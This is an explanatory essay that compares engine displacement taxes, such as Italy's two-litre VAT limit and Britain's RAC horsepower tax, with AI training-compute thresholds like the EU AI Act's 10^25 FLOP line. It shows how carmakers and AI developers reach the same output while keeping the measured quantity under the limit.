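# Engine displacement taxes and AI compute thresholds: how makers substitute around a measured quantity

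## What do engine size and training compute stand in for?

Engine displacement taxes charge a car by the volume its pistons sweep. AI compute thresholds attach legal duties to a model by the amount of arithmetic used to train it. Both measures stand in for something harder to measure, and makers can reach the same result in other ways. A car with a turbocharged two-litre engine is taxed as a two-litre car even when it has the power of a three-litre one, as several Italian models of the 1980s did. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half that amount, on the main training run of its V4.1-Flash model. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) rates the model level with closed frontier models on most benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o is older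 and much weaker, but Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from outside, puts it above the threshold, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

A rule's target is what lawmakers care about, and its proxy is the quantity the rule measures because the target is hard to measure. The proxy is usually one of the inputs a maker uses to get a result, and the rule doesn't measure the other inputs that contribute to the same result.

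| | Displacement tax | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A car's luxury or fuel use | A model's dangerous capabilities |
| Proxy (the measured input) | Litres or cubic centimetres | Operations spent on training |
| Unmeasured inputs | Air pressure in the cylinders, engine speed | Computation at the time of use, better algorithms, in some laws later training |
| Output | Power | What the model can do |

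Substitution means reaching the same output with less of the measured input and more of an unmeasured one. It has drawbacks. For example, a turbocharger adds parts, heat and wear, and without the tax the maker might have preferred a bigger engine.

A powerful engine or capable AI model can have a low official figure for displacement or training compute because its maker lawfully redesigned it. For example, an engineer may keep an engine at 1,998 cc because the tax jumps at 2,000, and add a turbocharger to recover the lost power. The maker may also have reported a false figure, by declaring 1,998 cc for an engine that measures 2,200, or by leaving out a stage of AI training that the rules count. Or the low figure may have nothing to do with the rule, since engineers learn to get more power from each litre and researchers learn to get more capability from each operation whether or not a law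 gives them a reason to.

These cases look much the same from outside, but they call for different remedies. Inspectors can deal with a false declaration. Redesign is lawful, so only a change in what the law measures will stop it. To keep up with ordinary technical progress, the legislature has to keep lowering the threshold, and in AI it would have to do so often. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A result that took 10²⁵ operations would then take 10²⁴ after a little over two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. A range this wide also means that nobody has measured the rate well.

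### Displacement

For an ordinary piston engine, displacement is the cross-sectional area of one cylinder, times the distance the piston travels (the stroke), times the number of cylinders. Four cylinders 86 mm across, with an 86 mm stroke, give 1,998 cc. An official can check the figure against a drawing or with a gauge, and it stays the same for the life of the engine.

It tracked power for a physical reason. An engine burns fuel in air, and the swept volume limits how much air it can draw in on each cycle. Engineers write the relation as

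power = mean effective pressure × displacement × working cycles per second

where mean effective pressure is the average pressure on the pistons that would account for the work the engine delivers per cycle. An engine without a compressor breathes air at atmospheric pressure, which keeps the first term within a narrow band. The strength and weight of the moving parts hold down the last. While both varied little from one car to the next, anyone who ranked cars by displacement got nearly the same order as by power.

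Larger engines also generally used more fuel, because they took in more air per cycle and so could burn more fuel, and because they usually sat in heavier cars. They cost more to build, and makers put them in their more expensive models, so a tax on displacement fell mostly on people who could afford it. But the equation does not fix pressure or speed. Both happened to be similar across the engines of the time, and an engineer with a reason to raise either one could do so.

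### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is easy to confuse with chip speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, which performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, one chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so developers run thousands at once.

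Most of this work has traditionally gone into pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one. The next stage, post-training, includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Epoch AI estimates that developers typically spent 100 times more on pre-training than on post-training until around September 2024, when researchers found ways to use much more compute effectively in post-training.

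Inference is the use of a finished model to answer a question or perform a task. One answer takes very little compute compared with training, but for a popular system the total across all users can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. A developer can also use more compute on a single question by letting the model reason at length or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, found no compute threshold in force that attaches a duty to it.

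For pre-training there is a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as much again, which makes 2 + 4. The European Commission (2025) gives this formula to developers in its guidelines on the AI Act, with a worked case: a model of 3.8 billion parameters that trained on 3.3 trillion tokens used

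6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP,

less than a hundredth of the 10²⁵ line. A model of 100 billion parameters would reach the line after about 17 trillion tokens.

The Commission offers the formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network on each token, and the usual practice for these is to count only the active parameters. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network but activates 16 billion per token when it generates text. With 45 trillion training tokens, the formula gives the 4.3 × 10²⁴ quoted above. This figure leaves out post-training, which would have to use more compute than all of pre-training to bring the model above the threshold.

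DeepSeek's larger model, V4-Pro, is closer to the threshold. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training compute at 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about 3 percent below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. But the formula leaves out some of the computation for long texts, and the Act also counts post-training, so this estimate is too rough to show whether V4-Pro is above or below the threshold.

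### Why compute looked like a guide to capability

Between 2010 and 2024, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year, and the models got better as it grew. Scaling laws quantify this improvement by relating training compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, ideally text it has not seen in training. On logarithmic axes the points fall close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same proportion. The equation is L ≈ aC⁻ᵇ, where C is training compute, L is the part of the loss that more training can remove, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. This pattern holds when the developer enlarges the model and its training data in suitable proportion, because a very large model trained on too little text wastes compute.

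This let developers train several small models, extend the line, and forecast the result of a large run before paying for it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 paper that the Commission cites for its formula, still calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. Lawmakers could likewise hope for a number, available in advance, that roughly predicts how capable a model will be.

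Lawmakers worry about a model's practical abilities, though, and these improve less regularly as loss falls. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance then rose well above chance at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The article replies that such scoring is often appropriate, since a sum is either correct or it isn't.

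Across many models, accuracy tends to rise with training compute, but the relationship is loose. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain) plots scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, against estimated compute. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, most models did little better than guessing. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On a set of hard mathematics problems, it rose by about 17 points, with much more scatter. Newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 scored above the trend on both tests. Because a tenfold increase in compute adds only about 12 points on GPQA Diamond, a moderate improvement in method can make up for a large difference in compute.

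### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, called compute "a very crude proxy" for risk because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They still judged compute the best available way to decide which models a regulator should look at.

Part of their case is practical. Training compute is a single number that a developer can easily work out from the model's design or from records of chip use. It does not go out of date as a benchmark does. Developers estimate it before starting a run that costs millions of dollars, so a regulator can ask for precautions, such as protection against theft of the model, before training begins. Outsiders can check the figure too, because a company that rents out chips can see how much computing a customer has used without seeing the customer's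 data or design. Cost also rises with compute, to about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶ on the paper's 2024 assumptions, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

The other reason to use compute is its link to capability, which the scaling laws describe. Direct tests of a model's capabilities would track risk better, but they are harder to carry out and come too late to serve as a first filter. Heim and Koessler therefore propose that crossing the compute threshold should trigger light duties, mainly to notify the regulator and evaluate the model. The safeguards the developer must adopt should then depend on the evaluation results. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires an online platform to assess its systemic risks once it reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU.

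Owners pay a displacement tax by the litre, and no official then checks whether the car is a luxury. A compute threshold can be cruder than a tax if it only selects models for further evaluation, because evaluation can clear a harmless model that used a great deal of compute. But a dangerous model below the threshold won't be evaluated unless someone has the power to call it in. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls short of 10²⁵ FLOP.

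How often that power would be needed depends on how easily developers can stay under the threshold without giving anything up. Heim and Koessler thought this would be hard because training compute is "difficult to reduce without also decreasing a model's capabilities and risks". They write that "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", a developer who cuts compute will "generally" get a less capable and therefore less risky model. By contrast, a developer might be able to adjust a benchmark score to avoid regulation with little effect on what the model can do. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability requires, but they class this as "natural progress rather than active circumvention attempts" and would deal with it by updating the threshold.

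The claim follows almost directly from the scaling laws if the method is held fixed. Similarly, an engine with fewer litres produces less power at a given pressure and speed. Car makers got around the tax by changing the pressure and the speed, so whether AI developers can get around a compute threshold depends on whether they can change their methods in the same way.

Developers can, to some extent, make a model more capable without more pre-training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, yet they recommend that regulators count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training and that re-measuring a model after every round of fine-tuning would be a heavy burden. To allow for future enhancements, they suggest setting the threshold up to about an order of magnitude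 lower. They also expect the ranking of models to stay the same, since developers can enhance large models as well as small ones, and some techniques work better on large ones. Similarly, if every car had a turbocharger, displacement would still separate strong cars from weak ones, and the legislature would only need to lower the threshold.

That defence fails if makers below the line raise their output per litre or per unit of compute more than makers above it do. AI developers' methods can differ greatly even at the same time. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3 was the best openly available pre-trained model when it came out, and that it used a tenth of the compute of the next best, Llama 3. Epoch AI credits three improvements in technique.

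The defence also fails if the threshold stays fixed while everyone improves. In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed the frontier of AI between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it had released that year, some of which advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases considerably fewer. That total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Capability had risen a long way since 2024, but the compute of those models was still within or below the 2024 range. Ordinary progress would produce that pattern even without regulation, because a developer that needs fewer operations also pays for fewer chips.

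## How did engineers get more power without a larger engine?

Car makers had two ways to get more power from a fixed displacement. They could raise the pressure in the cylinders, or they could run the engine faster. For a four-stroke engine, the kind in nearly every car, the power equation becomes

P = p × V × n / 2

where P is power in watts, p is mean effective pressure in pascals, V is displacement in cubic metres and n is engine speed in revolutions per second.

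The equation follows from the definition of work as force times distance. A steady pressure p on a piston of area A exerts a force pA, and over a stroke of length s it does work pAs. Since As is the volume the piston sweeps, the cylinders together do pV of work per cycle. The crankshaft turns twice per cycle because each piston makes four strokes, drawing in the mixture, compressing it, delivering power as the mixture burns, and pushing out the exhaust. At n revolutions per second, the engine therefore completes n/2 cycles per second.

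Take a two-litre engine (0.002 cubic metres) at a mean effective pressure of 10 bar, which is a million pascals or about ten times atmospheric pressure. At 6,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), or 100 per second, its power is

1,000,000 × 0.002 × 100 / 2 = 100,000 watts,

or 100 kW. At 15 bar the same engine gives 150 kW. A three-litre engine at 10 bar also gives 150 kW, and so does the two-litre engine at 10 bar and 9,000 rpm. A displacement tax depends only on V, so of these three 150 kW engines only the three-litre one costs its owner more in tax.

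### Raising the pressure

Ordinary petrol engines of the 1970s without a compressor reached a mean effective pressure of around 10 bar or less. A turbocharger raises this pressure by forcing more air into the cylinders. Exhaust gas, still hot and under pressure, spins a turbine connected by a shaft to a compressor, which draws in fresh air and squeezes it before it reaches the cylinders. With more air in each cylinder, the engine can burn more fuel per cycle, so the burning gas pushes harder on the pistons. When the intake pressure reaches the designer's limit, a valve called the wastegate opens and lets some of the exhaust bypass the turbine.

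Compressing air also heats it, so doubling its pressure less than doubles its density. Air that starts at 20°C reaches about 84°C when an ideal compressor doubles its pressure, and its density rises by only 64 percent. Real compressors heat it more. An intercooler, a radiator between the compressor and the engine, cools the air and recovers much of the lost density.

Heat also causes knock, the main limit on turbocharging. If the mixture in the cylinder gets too hot and dense, part of it ignites by itself before the flame from the spark plug arrives, and the jolt of pressure can break a piston. Designers of early turbocharged engines prevented this by lowering the compression ratio, the factor by which the piston squeezes the mixture before the spark, but a lower ratio wastes fuel. The textbook formula for the efficiency of an ideal petrol engine is 1 − 1/r^0.4, where r is the compression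 ratio, so a cut from 9 to 7 lowers the ideal efficiency from 58 to 54 percent. A government that taxes displacement to save fuel may therefore push makers towards engines that burn more fuel for the same work.

The turbine also takes a moment to speed up after the driver presses the accelerator. This delay, called lag, was one reason BMW dropped its 2002 Turbo in 1974, a year after launching it. Oldsmobile had sold a turbocharged car in 1962 but gave up the next year because the engine was unreliable. Even a good turbocharger raises the car's price, puts more load on the pistons and bearings, and needs extra cooling.

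### Running the engine faster

Higher speed strains the moving parts. A piston stops and reverses twice in every revolution, and the force this requires grows with the square of engine speed. In an engine with a 71 mm stroke at 7,200 rpm, the piston's acceleration peaks at more than 2,000 times gravity, so every 100 grams of piston pulls on its connecting rod about as hard as a hanging 200 kg weight would. Lighter pistons and rods reduce the force in proportion. A shorter stroke also reduces it, because the piston has less distance to cover in the same time. The designer then widens the cylinders to keep the same displacement.

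The engine must also take in air quickly. At 7,200 rpm an intake stroke lasts about four thousandths of a second, and if the cylinder doesn't fill in that time, p falls as n rises and the engine gains little power. Four small valves per cylinder leave a larger opening than two big ones. Each valve is also lighter, so its spring can close it in time at higher speeds. The drawbacks are a more complicated and expensive cylinder head, more friction, and an engine that often pulls weakly at the low speeds of everyday driving.

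BMW used this approach for Italy and for Portugal, which had a similar tax. Carscoops, a car news site, describes the 320iS as a two-litre version of the 2.3-litre M3, with a shorter stroke. It had no turbocharger. BMW removed about 14 percent of the displacement but lost only about 4 percent of the power, with 192 horsepower against the M3's 200. (Horsepower figures here are mostly metric, at 735.5 watts each. British and American horsepower are about 1 percent larger.)

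### Italy's tax on engines above two litres

Italy taxed large engines through value-added tax (VAT), which buyers pay as a percentage of the price. It charged a higher than normal rate on a list of luxuries, which included cars with engines above 2,000 cc.

Car histories disagree about the tax rates. Licata (2024), in *When Italy’s Tax Man Came Calling, These Small-Bore Exotics Were the Answer*, gives 38 percent for large engines from the aftermath of the 1973 oil crisis. Carscoops gives 20 percent below two litres and 35 percent above. Parliamentary papers resolve most of the disagreement. Segnana and Vettori (1982), in *Relazione delle Commissioni 6a e 10a riunite*, a report to the Italian Senate, record that the government raised the normal rate from 15 to 18 percent and the luxury rate from 35 to 38. It used a decree in August 1982, which lapsed, and then a second decree in October.

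There is less evidence for the 1970s. According to VareseNews' *Iva, 6 aumenti da quando è nata* (2013), the normal VAT rate began at 12 percent and rose to 14 in 1977. In August 1974, *Le modifiche strappate dal PCI ai decreti diminuiscono l'onere per le masse* (1974), in the Communist Party newspaper l'Unità, gave the rate for luxury goods as 30 percent but did not mention cars. Ferrari and Lamborghini both showed two-litre models that autumn, which suggests that large cars were already taxed at the luxury rate or soon would be.

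| | Normal rate | Luxury rate | Extra cost to the buyer of a luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1974 | 12% | 30% | 16% |
| Just before August 1982 | 15% | 35% | 17% |
| After the 1982 decrees | 18% | 38% | 17% |

The last column compares two cars with the same price before tax. If that price was 40 million lire, the car with the larger engine cost its buyer 8 million lire more after 1982. The Carscoops figure of 35 percent is therefore right for the years just before August 1982, but the normal rate in those years was 15 percent. The 20 percent figure may come from a separate rate on some other goods, which the same decrees raised from 18 to 20 percent.

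The full list appears in Senato della Repubblica's *Conversione in legge del decreto-legge 19 dicembre 1984, n. 853* (1984), the bill to confirm a later VAT decree. It groups cars above 2,000 cc with luxuries such as platinum, leopard and ermine furs, bottle-fermented sparkling wine, handmade oriental carpets and yachts of more than 18 tonnes. In the government's 1983 forecast, which Segnana and Vettori reprint, these goods accounted for only 0.4 percent of all sales subject to VAT. Segnana and Vettori agreed with critics that such high rates strongly tempted people to evade tax. They did not discuss lawful redesign, although Ferrari had shown a turbocharged two-litre car that same year.

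Like VAT, a one-off Italian tax on cars rose sharply at a threshold. The tax was 50,000 lire for a car rated at 20 fiscal horsepower, a unit used for tax purposes, and 200,000 lire for one rated at 21. In 1976 the owner of a car rated at 21 challenged the tax in a case that reached the Corte costituzionale, Italy's constitutional court.

The legislature sometimes changed the limit as well. In 1978 it raised the limit for diesel cars to 2,500 cc. The European Commission took Italy to court, arguing that the change came just as Italian industry was about to launch a diesel of slightly under 2,500 cc. The Court of Justice dismissed the case in its *Judgment of the Court* (1986) because the change also helped many imported diesels and large Italian petrol cars were still taxed at the higher rate. The court added that treating cars above a given capacity as luxuries was "not arbitrary or unreasonable".

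By then Ferrari had been selling a turbocharged two-litre car for four years. Six months after the judgment, Mischo (1987), one of the court's legal advisers, doubted whether displacement was still a good guide. In a footnote on a French car tax in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Mischo delivered on 16 June 1987*, he observed that mid-sized turbocharged and 16-valve engines could produce more power than much larger ones. He expected that most member states would have to review their car taxes as a result.

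### Ferrari's two-litre cars

Ferrari first responded to the tax with a smaller, weaker engine. The Dino 308 GT4 had a V8 of about 2.9 litres, which Ferrari rounded up to three. For the Dino 208 GT4, which appeared at the Turin motor show in 1974, engineers narrowed each cylinder from 81 to 66.8 mm and kept the 71 mm stroke. That reduced the engine's displacement to 1,990.64 cc, less than 10 cc below the limit.

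The smaller engine had 68 percent of the larger one's displacement and 67 percent of its power (170 horsepower against 255, by Licata's figures). Pressure and speed had hardly changed, so power fell roughly in proportion to V, as the equation predicts.

In this period a buyer could avoid the higher VAT rate only by giving up a third of the power, so displacement was still a fair guide to performance. But it already failed to distinguish luxury cars from ordinary ones. A customer could buy a V8 Ferrari, the 208 GT4, at the same VAT rate as a small Fiat, and Licata describes the car as nearly identical to the 308 inside and out.

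Other makers did much the same. Lamborghini built a 1,994 cc version of its Urraco and sold 66 between 1974 and 1979. Maserati followed in 1977 with a 1,999 cc Merak and built 190, while Ferrari sold 840 of the 208 GT4. All three engines were within 10 cc of the limit, a small example of bunching.

In 1980 Ferrari put its two-litre V8 into the body of the newer 308 GTB to make the 208 GTB. It was weaker still, at 155 horsepower. Ferrari built 300 of these cars in two years, including the open-topped GTS. Buyers liked the tax saving but wanted more performance, according to Aucock (2019) in *Ferrari 208 GTB Turbo*, an article on Ferrari's website. Aucock adds that the smaller engine more than halved the tax on a new car, which fits rates of 18 and 38 percent.

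The 208 GTB Turbo followed at the Turin show of 1982. It kept the same V8, which Pulman (2021), in *40 years of turbo*, gives as 1,991 cc, and added a single turbocharger from the German supplier KKK. Aucock gives 155 horsepower at 6,800 rpm for the old car and 220 at 7,000 rpm for the new one. Rearranging the power equation gives the mean effective pressure:

p = 2P / (V × n)

Before the turbocharger, the engine produced 114,000 watts (P) at 113.3 revolutions per second (n), so the pressure p was 228,000 / (0.001991 × 113.3) pascals, or about 10.1 bar. With the turbocharger, it produced 161,800 watts at 116.7 revolutions per second, which gives 13.9 bar. Power rose by 42 percent, with pressure up 38 percent and speed up only 3 percent.

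Ferrari replaced the car after launching the 328, the successor to the 308. The new two-litre model, called simply the GTB Turbo, had an intercooler and a water-cooled turbocharger. Its turning force, or torque, allows another check on the pressure. One cycle is two full turns, or 4π radians, so the work per cycle is 4π times the torque, and

p = 4π × torque / V

The published torque peaks are 125 pound-feet for the 208 GTB, 177 for the 208 GTB Turbo and 242 for the GTB Turbo. They give peak pressures of 10.7, 15.1 and 20.7 bar, so mean effective pressure almost doubled within a decade while the figure for the tax stayed the same. (Aucock puts the first turbocharger's gain in torque at only 18 percent, but this does not fit the figures that Licata and Carscoops give.)

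These results are close to what the physics of compressed air would predict. Licata gives the later engine's boost, the extra pressure from the turbocharger, as a little over 15 pounds per square inch. That is about one atmosphere, so the turbocharger roughly doubled the intake pressure, and the intercooler removed much of the heat. Pulman puts this boost 75 percent above that of the first turbocharged engine, so the earlier engine must have run at about 1.6 times atmospheric pressure. Without an intercooler, its air would have been about 40 percent denser than normal. Its peak mean effective pressure was 42 percent higher than that of the 208 GTB.

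The turbocharged engine needed changes to the car around it. Pininfarina, which designed the body, added cooling slots in the front spoiler, grilles in the bonnet, vents in the engine cover, air intakes behind the doors and a duct through the rear bumper. The GTB Turbo also needed a taller engine cover to fit the intercooler. Ferrari already made a larger engine that would have needed none of these changes.

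The cars Ferrari sold where the tax did not apply show what it built without that pressure. The power figures for both sets of cars, except those for the 328, come from Licata, Carscoops and Pulman.

| Introduced | Two-litre car for Italy | Horsepower | Larger-engined counterpart | Horsepower | Two-litre car's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Dino 208 GT4 | 170 | 308 GT4 | 255 | 67% |
| 1980 | 208 GTB | 155 | 308 GTBi | 214 | 72% |
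| 1982 | 208 GTB Turbo | 220 | 308 GTB Quattrovalvole | 240 | 92% |
| After the 328 | GTB Turbo | 254 | 328 GTB | 270 | 94% |

The rise in 1980 is misleading, because the two-litre car had become weaker and the three-litre car had lost even more power when Ferrari replaced its carburettors with fuel injection. The real gain came with the turbocharger in 1982, after which an Italian buyer gave up less than a tenth of the power to avoid the luxury rate. Sales also grew, to 687 of the first turbocharged model by 1985 and 1,136 of the second by 1989, although Italy's growing wealth may have contributed.

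### Maserati, Lancia and the larger market

Maserati had launched its own turbocharged two-litre car, the Biturbo, in December 1981, a few months before Ferrari. Its 1,996 cc V6 had two small turbochargers and produced 180 horsepower at 6,000 rpm, a brake mean effective pressure of 13.3 bar. The car was much cheaper than a Ferrari, and Maserati built tens of thousands of Biturbos and related models. Maserati enlarged the engine to 2.5 litres for export but kept the turbochargers, so the tax explains the engine's size better than it explains the turbocharging.

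The same engineering soon reached ordinary saloons. Lancia launched the Thema in 1984 with engines that included a turbocharged two-litre of 165 horsepower and a 2.8-litre V6 of 150. Buyers paid tax at the luxury rate of 38 percent on the V6, but 18 percent on the more powerful turbocharged car. Fiat sold a turbocharged two-litre Croma on the same platform. In 1991 Alfa Romeo put a turbocharged two-litre V6 in its 164 saloon, and at 210 horsepower it was also more powerful than the three-litre version.

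Displacement was a worse guide to power in these saloons than in the Ferraris. The 208 GTB Turbo was still slightly weaker than the 308, so the car with the larger engine was also the more powerful one. In the Thema, the smaller turbocharged engine was more powerful than the V6. Lowering the limit would not have corrected this, because any limit low enough to catch the turbocharged engine would also have caught the V6.

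### Would the turbochargers have come anyway?

Turbochargers were spreading in these years for reasons unrelated to Italian VAT. Porsche sold a turbocharged 911 from 1974, Saab a turbocharged 99 from the late 1970s, and Buick a turbocharged V6 from 1978. Renault introduced turbocharging to Formula One in 1977. Ferrari's racing team followed in 1981, and its 1982 car reputedly produced more than 650 horsepower from 1.5 litres. Aucock presents the 208 GTB Turbo's technology as a direct transfer from that car, and notes that the sales brochure featured Didier Pironi, one of its drivers.

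Racing and fashion would also explain Ferrari's most famous turbocharged cars. The 1984 GTO had a 2,855 cc engine with two turbochargers and 400 horsepower, and the 1987 F40 had a larger engine with 478 horsepower. Both engines were well over two litres, so both cars were taxed at the luxury rate.

The timing of the 208 GTB Turbo also suggests that changes in technology, rather than in the tax, led to the car. The tax gap was 18 points in 1974 and 20 points before and after the increase of 1982, so the reward for staying under two litres had barely changed in eight years. Over that time, Ferrari had gained experience with turbochargers. Porsche's success shows that a turbocharged sports car was already possible in 1974, but Ferrari had not yet raced one, and narrower cylinders were a much simpler way to get under the limit.

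In 1982 Ferrari turbocharged the two-litre car that it sold only in Italy. It also improved the three-litre 308 that it sold around the world, but with four valves per cylinder (*quattrovalvole* in Italian) and no turbocharger. The next generation followed the same pattern, with a turbocharger for the two-litre car and none for the 328. Racing does not explain this choice. If fashion had been the main reason, the 308 would have been the obvious car to turbocharge, because it had far more potential buyers.

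Most likely, racing and specialist suppliers made the turbocharger available, and the tax gave Ferrari a reason to fit one to its ordinary V8. The engine's size is stronger evidence of the tax's influence than the turbocharger is, because Ferrari had a three-litre V8 in production and, apart from the tax, had little reason to shrink it to 1,991 cc and then spend money recovering the lost power.

Carmakers did not always build a smaller turbocharged engine to avoid the higher tax rate. When the 348 replaced the 328 in 1989, Ferrari planned a twin-turbo two-litre version and built two prototypes with three turbochargers. Pulman reports that it dropped both projects because demand for the ordinary 348 was strong. Ferrari then put no turbochargers in its new road cars until 2014. Licata dates the end of Italy's higher rate to 1994, so Ferrari gave up its two-litre cars about five years before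 the tax advantage ended.

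## How did other engine taxes fare, and how were they repaired?

Italy kept its two-litre limit for petrol cars until it ended the higher rate, and never adjusted the limit for turbochargers. Other governments and the bodies that run motor racing changed their rules when the rules stopped working well. Some applied an equivalence factor, a multiplier that converts an unmeasured advantage into units of the measured quantity, for example by counting one turbocharged litre as 1.4 ordinary litres. Others kept displacement and added a second measure, such as power or price. Ireland switched to a measure closer to what the tax was meant to target, and Britain stopped measuring the engine.

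| Rule | Response or weakness | Repair | Kind of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, from 1909: width and number of cylinders | Narrow cylinders with long strokes | The same annual tax for every new car, from 1948 | Abandon the proxy |
| Motor racing: classes by displacement | Turbocharging | Displacement × 1.4, later × 1.7 | Multiply |
| Japan's smallest class of car: displacement and body size | Turbocharging and supercharging | Makers' agreed ceiling on power, from 1990 | Add a second measure |
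| China: displacement | Smaller turbocharged engines | Extra tax on very expensive cars, from 2016 | Add a second measure |
| Ireland: displacement | Rotary engines have a low official size, and displacement is a loose guide to emissions | Displacement × 1.5 for rotary engines, then a carbon dioxide tax on new cars from 2008 | Multiply, then move nearer the target |

### Britain's tax on cylinder width

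In 1906 the Royal Automobile Club (RAC), the main organisation of British motorists, devised a horsepower formula to help buyers compare cars. David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, adopted it for a new annual car tax in 1909. Anders Clausager, who tells the history of the tax in the Society of Automotive Historians' *Automotive History Review* (2015), suggests that motorists could hardly object to a formula from their own club. It was

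RAC horsepower = D² × N / 2.5

where D is the diameter of a cylinder (the bore) in inches and N is the number of cylinders. For a bore in millimetres, the divisor is 1,612.9.

The stroke is missing, and in 1906 there was a respectable reason for leaving it out. The power equation for a four-stroke engine has a second form,

P = p × A × S / 4

where A is the total area of the pistons and S is their average speed. The RAC filled in values typical of the time: a mean effective pressure of 90 pounds per square inch (6.2 bar), a piston speed of 1,000 feet per minute (about 5 metres per second) and an allowance for friction. Only the piston area was then left to vary, and it is proportional to D²N. The stroke drops out because an engine with a longer stroke reaches the same piston speed at fewer revolutions per minute.

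Pressure and piston speed both changed from their 1906 values. By 1935 the Standard Flying Twelve, a mid-sized saloon rated at about 12 horsepower, produced 44 horsepower.

The tax rose in wide steps at first. From 1921 it was £1 a year for each RAC horsepower. The government cut this to 15 shillings (£0.75) in 1935 and raised it to 25 shillings (£1.25) in 1940. Motor Sport's *A taxation anomaly which survived the budget* gives the case of the Austin Seven, which had four cylinders 56 mm across:

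56² × 4 / 1,612.9 = 7.8

Officials rounded fractions up, so the owner of an Austin Seven paid for eight horsepower.

Suppose a designer wants a two-litre engine with four cylinders. With a bore and stroke of 86 mm, it has a rating of 18.3 and is taxed as 19 horsepower. With a bore of 75 mm and a stroke of 113 mm, the displacement is almost the same, but the rating falls to just under 14, which saves the owner £5 a year at the 1921 rate. The designer could also keep the bore and lengthen the stroke, which adds displacement, and therefore torque, without raising the tax.

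British designers did this quickly. Clausager reports that the average ratio of stroke to bore in British cars was 1.12 in 1907, 1.37 by 1911 and 1.52 by 1924. At a given bore, the change from 1.12 to 1.52 increases displacement by 36 percent without raising the rating. Sir Peter Bennett, an MP whose companies supplied parts to car makers, told Parliament that designers took the bore as fixed, lengthened the stroke, raised the compression and increased engine speeds from about 1,800 to 3,000 rpm (Hansard, 1947). He said they also aimed just below the steps in the tax, with engines of 11.9 and 9.5 horsepower.

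Ford had to do the same to sell American cars in Britain. It narrowed the cylinders of the Model A's standard engine, which cut displacement from 3,285 to 2,033 cc and the rating from 23.8 to 14.9. Ferrari later used the same method for its first two-litre car in Italy.

Long strokes were also common in other countries in the early 1920s, so the British trend alone does not prove that the tax was responsible. The late 1930s offer a better comparison. Germany and France had taxed engine capacity rather than piston area, and had dropped those taxes by 1934. Their makers also built many small engines, but with wider cylinders. Clausager compares 13 British engines of under 1,300 cc from 1938–39 with 16 European engines of similar size. The average stroke-bore ratio was 1.56 for the British engines and 1.19 for the European ones. *What is the Ideal Stroke-Bore Ratio?* (Brockington, 1951) gives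 a narrower gap for pre-war petrol engines, 1.44 against 1.27. The German Opel Olympia, whose 1.5-litre engine had a bore larger than its stroke, had a British rating of 16, while most British cars of that size were rated at 12.

Long, narrow cylinders had mechanical disadvantages. Brockington compares two single-cylinder engines of equal capacity, one with a stroke-to-bore ratio of 1.5 and the other with a ratio of 0.75. At a piston speed of 2,000 feet per minute, the long-stroke engine turns at 2,000 rpm and the short-stroke engine at about 3,200. At equal pressure, the short-stroke engine therefore produces about 60 percent more power. A narrow cylinder also leaves less room for valves in its head. Of Britain's six largest makers, only Vauxhall and Morris had moved to overhead valves by 1939, and Morris had not done so for its smallest car.

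Historians disagree about whether the tax also made British cars small, and Clausager sets out both sides. Roy Church found no basis for the idea that the tax created the small British car, and pointed to similar engines in France and Germany. William Plowden thought the tax was already basic to the industry's strategy by 1920. The Depression also pushed buyers towards small cars. The tax's effect on the shape of the cylinders is much clearer than its effect on their size, because other countries had the Depression and expensive petrol but not the RAC formula.

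### Exports and the end of the horsepower tax

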